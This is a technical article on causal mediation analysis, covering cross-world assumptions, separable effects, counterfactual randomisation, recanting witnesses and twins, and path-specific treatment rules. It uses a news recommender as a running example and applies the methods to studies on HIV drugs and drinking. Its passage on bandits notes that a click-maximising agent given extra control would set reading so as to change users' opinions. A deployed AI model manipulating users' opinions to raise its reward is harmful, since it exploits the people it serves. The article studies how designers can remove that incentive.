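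Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of their example to see how large the error could be. With quality of life recorded as good or bad, the formula's error in the natural direct effect reached about 0.04. That is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017.

### The dispute

Steen and Vansteelandt describe a field roughly divided into sceptics and advocates of Pearl's model. The sceptics mainly object that no experiment can enforce or refute the cross-world assumption. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it "fundamentally metaphysical" for this reason. Some sceptics add that Y(a, M(a′)) is not well defined, since no intervention produces it.

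Advocates can answer that people ask such questions anyway. For example, a court in a discrimination case asks whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. They have also argued that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies the single-world assumption but not the cross-world one.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser reply to the second argument with a counterexample in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. Some villagers join a trial that randomly assigns them either a placebo or ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. The trial has a clinic that treats a side effect of the drug. Villagers outside the trial decide whether to buy the drug, and have no such clinic. Willingness to take medicine affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who uses the clinic inside it. Like the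 gene, this willingness links the mediator in one world to the outcome in the other.

An advocate could say that the analyst left a common cause out of the graph. Robins and colleagues accept that adding an arc for hidden confounding makes the graph correct under both models. But with the arc added, the graph no longer shows that the data determine the controlled direct effects, and an analyst who had not thought of the common cause would find no sign of it in any trial of the original variables. The example shows that "no hidden confounding" can mean two things, and that passing the experimental test establishes only the weaker one. Robins and colleagues still expect that passing it would almost certainly make a Bayesian more confident in the cross-world assumption.

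Andrews and Didelez point out that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, although *Testing identification in mediation and dynamic treatment models* (2024) calls some form of it necessary. If the action's direct effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect, which a trial can measure.

An analyst who makes no such assumption can still calculate bounds. For a yes-or-no mediator and outcome, they are

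```
lower = Σ_m max(0, P(M(a′) = m) + P(Y(a, m) = 1) − 1)
upper = Σ_m min(P(M(a′) = m), P(Y(a, m) = 1))
```

In the invented knee example, the answer must lie between 0 and 50%. The true value is at one end, and the mediation formula gives the midpoint. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting such bounds even when they are wide, because they show how much of a precise estimate comes from the extra assumption.

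The dispute does not affect the proof that an agent with a path-specific objective has no incentive to influence the delicate state, because correlated noise does not create a path from the action to that state. But a designer who estimates the score with the mediation formula relies on the cross-world assumption.

### Splitting the action into components

Robins and colleagues base their approach on a thought experiment like those Pearl used to motivate natural effects. In a trial, one group of smokers quits and the other keeps smoking. Researchers record who develops high blood pressure and who later has a heart attack. Nicotine-free cigarettes will soon go on sale, and the researchers want to predict how many heart attacks their users would have. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes do not affect blood pressure. Users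 of the new cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of people who quit and the other risks of people who smoke, so their heart attack outcome would be Y(1, M(0)).

The story never involves setting anybody's blood pressure. The intervention is on the cigarette. Robins and colleagues therefore replace the single action A with two components, nicotine N and the other toxins T, in an expanded graph:

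```
A → N → M → Y
A → T → Y
```

In the original trial, N and T always equal A. A later trial could separate them:

| Product | Nicotine | Other toxins | In the original trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cigarettes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Nicotine-free cigarettes | No | Yes | No |
| Nicotine without smoke | Yes | No | No |

We can predict the result for nicotine-free cigarettes from the original trial alone if two conditions hold. The other toxins must not change how many people have high blood pressure, and nicotine must not affect heart attacks among people with the same blood pressure and the same exposure to the other toxins. Suppose 20% of those who quit have high blood pressure, and smokers have heart attacks at a rate of 10% with high blood pressure and 5% without. The predicted heart attack rate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%.

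This is the mediation formula again, but now its prediction can be tested. If a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes finds a rate of 8%, at least one of the conditions is false. Effects defined this way are called separable effects. The components must be real things that an experimenter can vary, because giving the action two names and calling them components satisfies the equations without describing a trial that anyone could run.

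The approach also works when the mediation formula fails. In the river blindness case, researchers could open a clinic for villagers outside the trial and observe their vision. That would measure the clinic's effect among people who choose the drug for themselves, even if willingness to take medicine plays a hidden role. The villagers would have to decide about the drug before hearing of the clinic, because the clinic might otherwise change their decision.

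Some actions can be split into components more convincingly than others. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, consider such a split reasonable in carefully engineered settings, such as vaccines with one ingredient that produces immunity and another that produces side effects, and more contentious elsewhere. A news site can split a recommendation into a headline and a text, but the headline also affects whether people read the text, so the two do not act along separate paths. A trial of mismatched headlines and texts would still measure a real effect, but the site could not predict that effect from a trial of ordinary articles.

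### Why splitting fails with a recanting witness

Even if the designer found two clean components, one that acts on clicks directly and another that acts only on reading, separate trials of the two could not show how many of the clicks that follow from reading come from reading itself and how many from changed opinions. Splitting the second component further, into the topic and length of the article for example, would not help. Any combination of topic and length leads each user to read a single amount, but the designer's restriction requires two amounts for the same user, W(a) for clicks and W(a′) for opinions.

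Robins and colleagues show this in general by adding a variable L that the action affects and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. If only nicotine affects L, or only the other toxins do, the original trial predicts the results of all four products, although each case needs a different formula. If both affect L, researchers have to run the new trial. But no product in any of these cases gives L its smoking value for one purpose and its non-smoking value for another.

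A trial of the right components can therefore overcome hidden confounding but not a recanting witness. When there is no recanting witness, Robins and colleagues prove that each path-specific effect equals the effect of an intervention on an expanded graph with one component for every arrow leaving the action. This matches Avin and colleagues' result that, in such cases, all the cuts can be moved to those arrows.

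### Randomising what one mechanism receives

Counterfactual randomisation extends this idea from the action to any variable in the graph. Ordinary randomisation of a variable X erases its natural value and sends the new value to everything that X affects. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim define an operation that sets the value of X only for chosen children of X. The other children still receive the natural value, and the experimenter can still record it. The auditors in the speeding-ticket example did this by editing the footage. An experimenter can also do it by asking people what they intend to do and then assigning them an action at random.

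Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it with the operations available. Their algorithm takes a causal graph, a list of those operations and the desired distribution. It goes through the variables in causal order and records the inputs each mechanism would have to receive. If one mechanism needs two different inputs for the same unit, the algorithm reports failure. They prove that it fails only when no sequence of the available operations would produce samples from the distribution.

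There is a simpler test for an experimenter who can randomise every arrow separately. List every variable that the calculation needs, together with the conditions under which it needs it. The distribution is realizable if and only if no variable appears under two different conditions. For the recommender, the test gives:

| Quantity, for one user | Reading needed under | Realizable? |
|---|---|---|
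| Clicks with the new headline and the default text | a′ | Yes |
| Clicks with the new article, and opinions as if the user had read nothing | a | Yes |
| Clicks with the new article, and opinions as after the default | a and a′ | No |
| Clicks after each of the two articles | a and a′ | No |

The last row is an instance of the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same outcome for one unit under two treatments. Many writers take this as a starting point, but Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the assumption that a unit can go through each mechanism only once. Their test shows that the problem rules out less than people often suppose, because two *different* outcomes of one unit, each under a different treatment, can be realizable.

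Their fairness example uses such a pair. A college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for a scholarship. The college wants to avoid cases where an applicant passes the first screening and fails the second, but would have passed the second if they were of a different race. Measuring this requires the admission decision when the first model takes an applicant to be of one race, and the scholarship decision when the second model takes the same applicant to be of another.

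An ordinary experiment puts a randomly chosen name, typical of one race, on each test application and sends it to both models under that name. A penalty based on such experiments does not reliably prevent the unfairness. Nearly half of 1,000 simulated pairs of models trained this way had an unfairness score above 5%. The college can instead send the same application to the two models under different names. When Raghavan and Bareinboim based the penalty on those results, the trained models nearly always met the requirement. The method assumes that nothing in the application except the name reveals the candidate's race.

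### What this gives the recommender's designer

A designer who wants to remove the path from reading through opinions to clicks might try to randomise what opinions receive from reading. This would be possible if O were a profile that a program compiles from each user's reading log, because the site could edit the log before the program sees it. A person's real opinions form from the same reading that prompts the clicks, so there is no log to edit. But even with this power, the designer could not measure the path-specific effect. The experiment would go as follows:

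1. Show the user the new article and let them read it or not, which gives W(a).
2. Draw a value w′ at random from the distribution of reading under the default article, and let opinions respond to w′ instead of to W(a).
3. Record whether the user clicks.

The draw is independent of the user's own reading, so the click rate in this experiment is the interventional analogue, not the nested counterfactual. This rate is the 8/9 calculated earlier in both populations of readers from the proof by Avin and colleagues, but the new article's score under the path-specific objective is 1 in the first population and 5/6 in the second.

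To get the right number, the site would have to set each user's opinions to that user's own W(a′) instead of a random draw, but it cannot observe W(a′) for a user who has already been shown the new article.

Information about users from before the experiment could narrow the range of possible scores. Nabi and Benkeser study a "susceptibility marker", a pre-treatment characteristic that determines what a person's mediator would be under the reference treatment. In one of their examples, a vaccine trial, the marker shows who would catch the infection if unvaccinated. With such a marker, the nested counterfactual becomes an average of ordinary controlled outcomes, one for each value of the marker.

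For the recommender, the marker might be a habit of reading whatever the editor puts at the top of the page. People with the habit would always read the default article, and people without it would read neither article. The new article would then score 5/6, as it does under noise monotonicity. If the site could observe the habit, it could test these claims, for instance by checking whether anyone without it reads either article. Few readers are this predictable, and Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

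### Identification and bounds from counterfactual data

When an experimenter cannot sample a quantity directly, it might still be possible to determine it by combining data from counterfactual randomisation with other data. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that decides whether this is possible. It breaks the quantity into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden causes, and tries to compute each factor from one of the available experiments. They prove that when the algorithm fails, no method could determine the quantity from the same causal graph and data.

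In a new version of the speeding-ticket example, obstacles on the road affect how fast people drive and also appear in the footage, where they may confuse the ticketing system. Because of this hidden common cause, ordinary experiments can't determine the direct effect of car colour on tickets. Changing the car's colour in the footage makes this possible, because each driver's speed still corresponds to the car's real colour. In a simulation with 10,000 samples from each experiment, ordinary data left a range of possible values for the nested counterfactual, while the edited footage gave a single value, which matched the true value of 0.686.

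Counterfactual data can still give tighter bounds on quantities that are unrealizable even in principle. Suppose a third of a site's users choose to get the news as text, a third as video and a third as audio. Half of those who choose text click, and so do half of those who choose video. In a trial that gives everybody video, half click. Of the users who chose text and did not click, the share who would have clicked after a video could be anything from none to all, given these facts.

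Now suppose the site asks users what they want and then assigns a format at random. Of those who want text but get video, 90% click. So out of every 100 people who want text, 10 would not click on a video, while 50 would not click on text. At most 10 of those 50 would also not click on a video, so at least 40 of them, or 80%, would have clicked on one.

The gain depends on having at least three options. With only text and video, the site could calculate the response of those who chose text, without asking anyone, by subtracting the clicks of those who chose video from the total in the trial. Raghavan and Bareinboim's formula for bounds from ordinary data leaves out this subtraction, so with two options it makes counterfactual data look more useful than they are.

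The same point applies to their example of a counselling programme for drug addiction. With ordinary data, they estimate that the average benefit of counselling everyone lies between −1.3 and 1.6 on their scale. With counterfactual data, it lies between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not normally have received counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would. The programme should therefore reverse its usual assignments, counselling the first group and not the second. This finding is valuable, but because there are only two options, the improvement comes from deciding separately for the two groups, not from information that ordinary data lack.

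Experiments cost money, so it helps to know in advance which ones will tighten the bounds. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) scores an experiment by how much it is guaranteed to narrow the bounds, whatever its result. In one of the paper's examples, observational data leave a range of width 0.6. Either of two experiments guarantees a width of at most 0.5, and both together guarantee at most 0.4. Finding the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. However, two tests that use only the graph and the question eliminated between 50% and 88% of the candidate experiments on average. For the recommender's restriction, once the site's operators know the two reading rates and how reading and opinions affect clicks, no further experiment on the same variables would guarantee narrower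 bounds.

### Bandits with counterfactual actions

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the rewards. The usual aim is to find the option with the highest average reward when the agent imposes it regardless of circumstances. Bareinboim and colleagues also define counterfactual policies, which take into account the action the agent was about to choose. In one of their examples, set in a casino, the policy is to always do the opposite of what one first intended. Such a policy can do better because an intention may carry information about hidden causes that also affect the reward.

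Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate this with a woman who wants to limit her time on a social media platform. The platform tracks her and exploits her habits. Every evening she uses it on either her computer or her phone, and sees an advertisement when she logs in. She can try four strategies:

| Strategy | Evenings within her limit |
|---|---|
| Use whichever device she feels like using | 65% |
| Use the device that does best on average | 70% |
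| Note which device she feels like using, then use the best one given that | 75% |
| Also log in on a random device to see the advertisement, and take it into account | 80% |

The fourth strategy uses her choice of device three times in one evening: as an intention, as the cause of the advertisement, and as the device she finally uses. This is realizable because each use goes through a different mechanism. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, in bandit problems with this general structure, no strategy based on realizable quantities does better on average.

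Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study agents that know the causal graph but not the functions. If an agent has the experimental means, it can take counterfactual actions, which can send different values of a variable to different mechanisms. They show how to use the graph to discard actions that are equivalent to others or cannot be better, while keeping at least one optimal action. The best counterfactual action is never worse than the best ordinary one, because the agent can always send every mechanism the same value.

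The extra control is a risk for a designer who wants to forbid a pathway, because these agents maximise total reward. In both populations of readers, changed opinions are enough to produce a click. A bandit that could set the reading value affecting opinions would always choose "read", and its click rate would be 100%. The designer would have to draw this value from the default distribution instead of letting the agent choose it, as in the experiment with the edited reading log.

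## What observational data can show about a pathway

Most mediation analysis uses records of what people did rather than experiments on the mediator. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) cites a count in which about 60% of recent papers in leading social psychology journals contained at least one mediation test. A website's logs are also observational. They show what users read and clicked, but nobody assigned users their reading or opinions.

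### The mediation formula

To estimate a pathway effect from such records, the analyst compares people who are alike in every relevant way. Let C stand for characteristics recorded before the action, such as age. The mediation formula then becomes

```
P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_{c,m} P(y | a, m, c) · P(m | a′, c) · P(c)
```

For each type of person c, the analyst looks up how often each level of the mediator occurs under the default action. The analyst then takes the outcome at each level from people of the same type who received the new action.

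Steen and Vansteelandt's example is a job-search programme from a real trial. Researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. Suppose we want to know how much the workshops reduce depression by helping people find work. The rates below are invented, and we assume the two groups are the same size.

| Depression at the start | Found work after booklet | Found work after workshop | Depressed after workshop, with work | Depressed after workshop, without work |
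|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| High | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

If people attended the workshop but found work as often as they would have with the booklet, the rate of depression would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14% in the first group and 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 44% in the second, for an average of 29%. With the workshop's own employment rates, the depression rates are 13% and 40%, for an average of 26.5%. Finding work therefore accounts for a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. Ignoring depression at the start would give an estimate of 3.1 points, because people who began less depressed found work more often and would have been less depressed afterwards anyway.

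The formula is correct under the cross-world assumption and four further conditions:

- Among people with the same C, no hidden cause affects both the action and the mediator, or both the action and the outcome. Randomising the action guarantees this.
- Among people with the same C and the same action, no hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. Randomising the action does not help here, because people do not find jobs at random.
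- The action affects nothing in C. Otherwise C may contain a recanting witness.
- The data contain every combination that the formula needs, a condition called positivity. If everyone in the first group who attended a workshop had found work, nobody could have supplied the 20% in the table.

Instead of using the formula, many analysts regress the outcome on the action and the mediators, and treat the action's coefficient as its direct effect. Shpitser shows that this estimate can be wrong if a hidden cause affects both a mediator and the outcome. He compares the mediator to a hallway light with a switch at each end. If Alice sees the light come on and knows she did not touch her switch, she can conclude that Uma, at the other end, flipped hers. Without knowing the state of the light, she could not infer anything about Uma's switch from her own. Similarly, holding the mediator fixed in a regression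 makes the action and the hidden cause related. The action's coefficient then includes some of the hidden cause's effect, and is usually nonzero even if the action has no direct effect.

### Hidden common causes and the recanting district

Suppose motivation, which nobody recorded, affects both who finds work and who becomes depressed. The trial still gives the workshop's total effect, but the mediation formula fails. It would have to use the same person's motivation to predict employment with the booklet and depression with the workshop, and no participant received both.

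Shpitser extended the recanting witness criterion to cases with hidden causes. His version uses districts, which are groups of observed variables. They include only the outcome and the variables that lie after the action and can affect the outcome. Two variables are in the same district if they share a hidden cause or if a chain of such pairs connects them. A district is recanting if a kept path and a forbidden path both start with an arrow from the action into that district. A recanting witness is the special case in which both paths enter through the same variable.

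Here are two graphs from Steen and Vansteelandt. In both, the analyst wants Y(a, M(a′)), and a hidden cause affects M and Y:

```
Fails:    A → M → Y        and  A → Y
Passes:   A → L → M → Y    and  A → Y
```

In the graph that fails, M and Y form one district. The new action enters it at Y and the default action enters it at M. In the graph that passes, the variable L carries all of the action's influence on M and forms a district of its own. The default action now enters at L, so M and Y no longer receive conflicting instructions, and the answer is

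```
P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ_l P(y | a, l) · P(l | a′)
```

The mediator M does not appear in this formula because L, which affects the outcome only through M, can take its place. In the job-search example, L could be the number of interviews a person gets, provided that workshops help people find work only by getting them interviews and that interviews affect mood only by leading to jobs. A news site could likewise use data on readers' comments instead of surveying its users' opinions, if an article changed opinions only through the comments below it and the comments affected clicks only through opinions.

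Shpitser proved that when there is no recanting district, observational data determine a path-specific effect exactly when they determine the total effect. When there is a recanting district, he shows how to build two models that share the same graph and give the same results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects.

The main example is HIV treatment over two months. The drugs can be toxic, and side effects may lead patients to skip doses. Researchers want to know how the drugs affect survival by changing adherence, with toxicity kept as it would be without treatment. A patient's general health, which is not in the data, affects both toxicity and survival, so the two form one district. The effect is still identifiable because both receive the default action. It would not be identifiable if another hidden cause affected both toxicity and adherence in the second month,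 because adherence would then join the district. Nor would it be identifiable if adherence in the first month affected toxicity in the second, because adherence would then be a witness.

### Merging paths or assuming a correlation

Adjusting for background characteristics cannot remove a witness. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) sets out several ways to proceed and applies them to the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure. Drinking may act through body mass index (BMI) alone, through GGT (a liver enzyme) alone, through BMI and then GGT, or through neither. BMI is a witness for some of the effects along these four paths.

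One option is a coarser decomposition, which estimates a single combined effect for the path through BMI alone and the path through both BMI and GGT. This combined effect, the effect through GGT alone and the direct effect are all identifiable. Merging the two paths through GGT instead would not work, because it would still separate the two paths that leave BMI. For the recommender, the coarser effect would treat reading and opinions as one route, which the designer wants to avoid.

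Another option keeps the original effect but reports it as a function of a number that the data cannot supply. Here the number is the correlation between a man's BMI if he drinks heavily and his BMI if he does not, among men with the same background. Daniel and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fit one model for BMI given drinking, another for GGT given drinking and BMI, and a third for blood pressure given all three.
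2. Choose a correlation and simulate both BMIs for every man.
3. Feed whichever BMI each path requires into the other two models, and calculate the effects.
4. Repeat with other correlations.

The data cover 1,275 men from Izhevsk in Russia, who had served as the comparison group in an earlier study of drinking and early death. Daniel and colleagues defined heavy drinking as more than 10 litres of pure alcohol in the previous year, and adjusted for age, socio-economic status and smoking. They found that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.6 mmHg. The table shows one of the 24 ways to divide this total among the four paths, with 95% confidence intervals:

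| Path | Effect in mmHg if the two BMIs are perfectly correlated | Effect in mmHg if they are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Neither BMI nor GGT | 5.08 (1.38 to 8.78) | 5.09 (1.53 to 8.66) |
| BMI alone | −0.36 (−1.01 to 0.28) | −0.54 (−1.22 to 0.14) |
| GGT alone | 2.96 (1.05 to 4.87) | 3.06 (1.10 to 5.01) |
| BMI and then GGT | −0.05 (−0.20 to 0.10) | 0.04 (−0.24 to 0.32) |

The unknown correlation hardly matters in this study, because little of the effect passes through BMI and the evidence for interactions is weak. The crude measure of drinking is a bigger problem. The analysis records only whether a man drank heavily, and his GGT level may reflect how much he drank. Some of the effect attributed to GGT may therefore come from the alcohol itself, as Daniel and colleagues acknowledge.

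For the recommender, the correlation matters a great deal. Let ρ be the correlation between whether a user would read the new article and whether the same user would read the default. In the example with two populations of readers, the new article's score is

```
score = (8 − ρ) / 9
```

The correlation ρ is −1 in population 1 and 1/2 in population 2. The crossword, which has a click rate of 0.9, loses to the new article only if ρ is below −0.1. Daniel and colleagues' method assumes that the correlation is zero or positive. This assumption is reasonable for body weight, since a man who is heavy when he drinks would probably also be fairly heavy if he didn't. It is much less reasonable for articles that appeal to opposite kinds of reader, and here it would wrongly rule out population 1.

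An analyst who assumes nothing about the correlation can report bounds instead of a single number. For the new article, the path-specific effect compared with the default lies between 0 and 1/6. These bounds assume that the click rates and the effect of reading on opinions are known. Hidden common causes and small samples would widen them.

### Miles's objection to interventional analogues

An interventional analogue avoids the unknown correlation by giving each user the opinions of someone chosen at random. The biostatistician Caleb Miles objected that this analogue can be nonzero even if the action affects no one through the mediator.

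Suppose half of a site's users open every article and the other half open none. A new article changes the opinions of those who open it, but they click on the next story whatever they think. The other users would click only if their opinions changed, which never happens, so the article gains no clicks by changing opinions. But half of all users have changed opinions after the new article, compared with none after the default. If an analyst assigns each user an opinion drawn at random from the whole population, half of those who never open articles receive changed opinions and click. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

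The analyst could respond by examining opinions separately for the two kinds of user, which gives an effect of zero. This works as long as the site knows which kind each user is before it makes a recommendation. If the recommendation affects who opens an article, dividing users this way means adjusting for a consequence of the recommendation.

A defender could also accept the example and claim less for the method. The figure of 1/4 correctly predicts what would happen if somebody spread the changed opinions at random across all users. A health department may want to know this when it plans a campaign to change a habit across a whole population. But the figure isn't evidence that the article works by changing opinions. For an agent's designer, the objection matters more for audits than for training. A random draw of opinions still removes the agent's incentive to change them, but an auditor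 who relied on the interventional effect could wrongly conclude that a recommender benefits from changing opinions.

### Recanting twins

Iván Díaz responded to the problem in 2023 by redefining the effect. His method draws a second value of the witness at random, called the recanting twin, and uses it for one of the two conflicting purposes. To measure the path from reading to clicks, the analyst switches the user's own reading from the default to the new article, while the user's opinions follow from the twin's reading of the default. To measure the path through opinions, the analyst lets opinions follow from the user's own reading, while clicks respond directly to the twin's reading. Paths that do not involve the conflict keep their ordinary path-specific effects. The path effects plus a further term add up to the total effect, and that term is zero if the variable is not a witness.

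According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, a twin effect is always zero if the path plays no role for anybody. In the example with users who open every article or none, the twin effects through opinions are zero, because each user's opinions still follow from that user's own reading. The effects may still be misleading when a path does play a role, as the two populations show:

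| Effect of the new article on clicks | Population 1 | Population 2 | Recanting twins, either population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through reading but not opinions | +1/6 | 0 | −1/18 |
| Through reading and then opinions | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/9 |
| Total | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

In population 1, the first twin effect has the wrong sign. In population 2 it is negative, even though switching the reading of any user with default opinions would not change that user's clicks. This does not contradict the guarantee, because reading would affect some of these users' clicks if their opinions had not changed. The extra term happens to be zero here, so a small value does not show that the twin effects are accurate.

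The same paper, from July 2026, compares twin effects with ordinary path-specific effects more generally. The two kinds of effect are equal if the outcome is linear in the witness and the mediator, with no interaction between them. They have the same sign if the path affects everyone in the same direction. The researchers ran simulations with 320 combinations of parameters to see what happens when these conditions fail. In the scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of cases, although the abstract gives 56% as the highest rate. The signs differed for the effect through the witness alone in 8% to 28% of cases, and for the effect through both variables in 18% to 37%.

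These percentages do not show how often the methods would disagree in practice, because the researchers did not choose the parameters to match any real application. Rankings disagreed more often as the correlation between the two values of the witness became more negative, and that correlation cannot be learned from the data. The size of the extra term did not predict disagreement. Some of the errors were small, since with a yes-or-no witness and outcome, effects that differed in sign were usually within 0.05 of each other.

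The paper also gives an upper bound on the gap between the two kinds of effect for yes-or-no outcomes, but the tighter version does not always hold. Its derivation assumes that switching the witness changes a person's outcome under the original definition exactly when it does so with the twin. Suppose each user reads about one of ten equally common topics, and the new article moves every user on to the next topic, with the tenth followed by the first. Users click unless the topic they have just read comes right after the one that shaped their opinions. With default opinions, the new article takes every user from clicking to not clicking, an effect of −1. The twin effect is 0, so the gap is 1, but the formula limits it to 0.2. The looser version, which uses only the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, is valid. For the recommender, the range of 0 to 1/6 is simpler to use because it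 bounds the original effect directly.

### When nobody has measured the witness

Identifying some effects requires measuring a variable that may be missing from the data. For instance, with two mediators in sequence, the effect through the second alone is identifiable if the data include the first. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how to estimate this effect when the first mediator is hidden but two proxies (imperfect indicators) for it are available.

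Neither proxy may have any connection with the second mediator except through the hidden one and background characteristics. The action may directly affect the first proxy but not the second, and the second may directly affect the outcome but not the first. Both must also vary enough with the hidden variable to reflect all its differences. One of their methods has three steps:

1. Among people who received the default action, find a function of the second proxy and the second mediator whose average matches the average outcome at every level of the first proxy and the second mediator.
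2. Among people who received the new action, find a function of the second proxy alone whose average matches that of the first function at every level of the first proxy.
3. Average the second function over the proxy values found under the default action.

The result estimates what the outcome would be if the new action affected only the second mediator, and did so directly. Wu and colleagues' preferred estimator combines several such methods. In simulations with 1,000 people and linear relationships, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 92% of the time. When the researchers treated the proxies as if they were the hidden variable, the intervals contained the true value only 21% to 34% of the time.

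Wu and colleagues applied the method to American students who took either a college preparatory or a general track in high school. They estimated how the preparatory track affects adult wages by raising test scores, apart from its effect on traits such as self-discipline. For students with the traits that the preparatory track produces, the gain in scores raised wages by $3.18 an hour (95% interval 1.17 to 5.20). For students with the traits that the general track produces, it lowered wages by $3.47 an hour (0.46 to 6.47). They suggest that academic ability without matching self-discipline may lead to conflict at work and frequent job changes.

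That result depends heavily on the proxies, which must meet two requirements that are both open to doubt. One set consists of lateness, absence and time spent on homework, so the method requires that homework has no direct effect on test scores. The other consists of suspensions, fights and arrests, which the choice of track can affect only through the hidden traits if the method is to work.

A news site might use this method if headlines also changed opinions directly, the designer wanted to forbid only that direct effect, and the logs contained only rough indicators of reading, such as scrolling. The method would not help with the designer's original restriction, because even a perfect measure of reading is not enough for that.

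### Logs from a deployed agent

Unlike an epidemiologist, the designer of an agent controls how the agent chooses its actions. If the site records everything that the recommender used to make each choice, no hidden cause can affect both the recommendation and the clicks. If the recommender also makes some choices at random, the logs will contain different recommendations for similar users. A recommender that always shows political news to political readers produces no data on how those readers respond to anything else.

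Neither precaution randomizes reading or opinions. A conversation with a friend or a dramatic news event can change a user's opinions and also send the user to the site. Opinions and clicks then belong to the same district, so the designer could not separate the opinion route from the others even in a simpler graph where reading was not a witness. Logs also seldom contain opinions, and inferring them from clicks means using the outcome to measure the mediator. The problem with GGT can also arise if the log records that the site sent an article but not whether it appeared on the user's screen. Reading time then partly measures exposure to the headline, and the analysis will attribute some of the headline's effect to reading.

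An agent that treats groups of users differently also needs to know the effects within each group. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, give an algorithm that decides whether data determine a path-specific effect within a subgroup. In one of their graphs, which has hidden variables, the data determine the distribution of Y(a, M(a′)) for the whole population but not for groups with different background characteristics. On a site described by that graph, the designer could learn how many clicks an article would get on average if opinions stayed as they would be under the default, but not the separate figures for sports fans and political readers. The recommender would need those figures to choose different articles for each group.

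## Decision rules trained on real data with forbidden pathways

Medical statisticians also need pathway effects for different kinds of people, because they choose treatments for individual patients. Researchers in algorithmic fairness restrict predictors in a related way, so that a protected attribute, such as race or sex, may influence a decision only along permitted paths. Both groups have trained decision rules on real people's records.

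### Choosing HIV drugs for their direct effect

An HIV drug can look bad in patients' records either because it is weak or because its side effects lead people to skip doses. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, showed how to choose drugs for their chemical effect alone. Let C be what the doctor knows about a patient, M the patient's adherence, Y the patient's later health, and a′ a reference drug, perhaps one that is easy to take. The aim is to find the rule f, which assigns a drug to each kind of patient, that maximises

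```
E[Y(f(C), M(a′))] = Σ_{c,m} E[Y | f(c), m, c] · P(m | a′, c) · P(c)
```

This is the mediation formula with a rule in place of the new action. It is also a path-specific objective for a single decision, with adherence in place of readers' opinions. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) had already defined the outcomes of such rules.

Nabi and colleagues prove that records are enough to determine the outcome of a rule that makes several decisions in a row, under three main conditions. Doctors must have chosen drugs on the basis of the recorded history. Every relevant combination of history, drug and adherence must occur. A hidden cause may affect health in every period, but it must not also affect adherence or the choice of drug.

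The proof also depends on which arrows carry the reference drug, and here only the arrows that run directly from a drug to adherence carry it. If a drug improves a patient's health in the first six months, and healthier patients take their pills more regularly, the rule gets credit for the improved adherence. If the researchers had forbidden that route too, health at six months would have been a recanting witness, as users' loyalty was for the recommender.

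One of the training methods adapts Q-learning, which works backwards from the last decision and estimates the value of each treatment given the patient's history. The path-specific version weights each record by the probability that the patient would have behaved the same way (adhering or not) on the reference drug, divided by the probability of that behavior on the drug they took. Suppose 90% of patients adhere to the reference drug and 50% to a harsher one. Patients who adhered to the harsher drug then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and those who didn't adhere get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After weighting, the adherence rate in the harsher-drug group is 90%, the same as on the reference drug.

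The data came from a treatment programme in Nigeria that enrolled more than 50,000 patients on five standard drug regimens. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune function that is better when higher. The researchers held both adherence and drug toxicity at reference levels. They compared the resulting rules with ordinary rules that maximise the total effect:

| Method | Log CD4 observed | Path-specific rule (95% interval) | Ordinary rule (95% interval) |
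|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula, two decisions | 5.64 | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Q-learning, two decisions | 5.64 | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| Value search, one decision | 5.54 | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation, one decision | 5.54 | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

The path-specific rule does better in three of the four rows, but the intervals overlap in all four. The estimates for two decisions are also hard to believe. A log count of 5.64 corresponds to about 280 cells per cubic millimetre, and 7.34 to about 1,540, which is above the normal range of 500 to 1,500. Reallocating the same regimens would hardly produce counts that high. More likely, the search for the best treatment favours treatments whose benefits the model overestimates.

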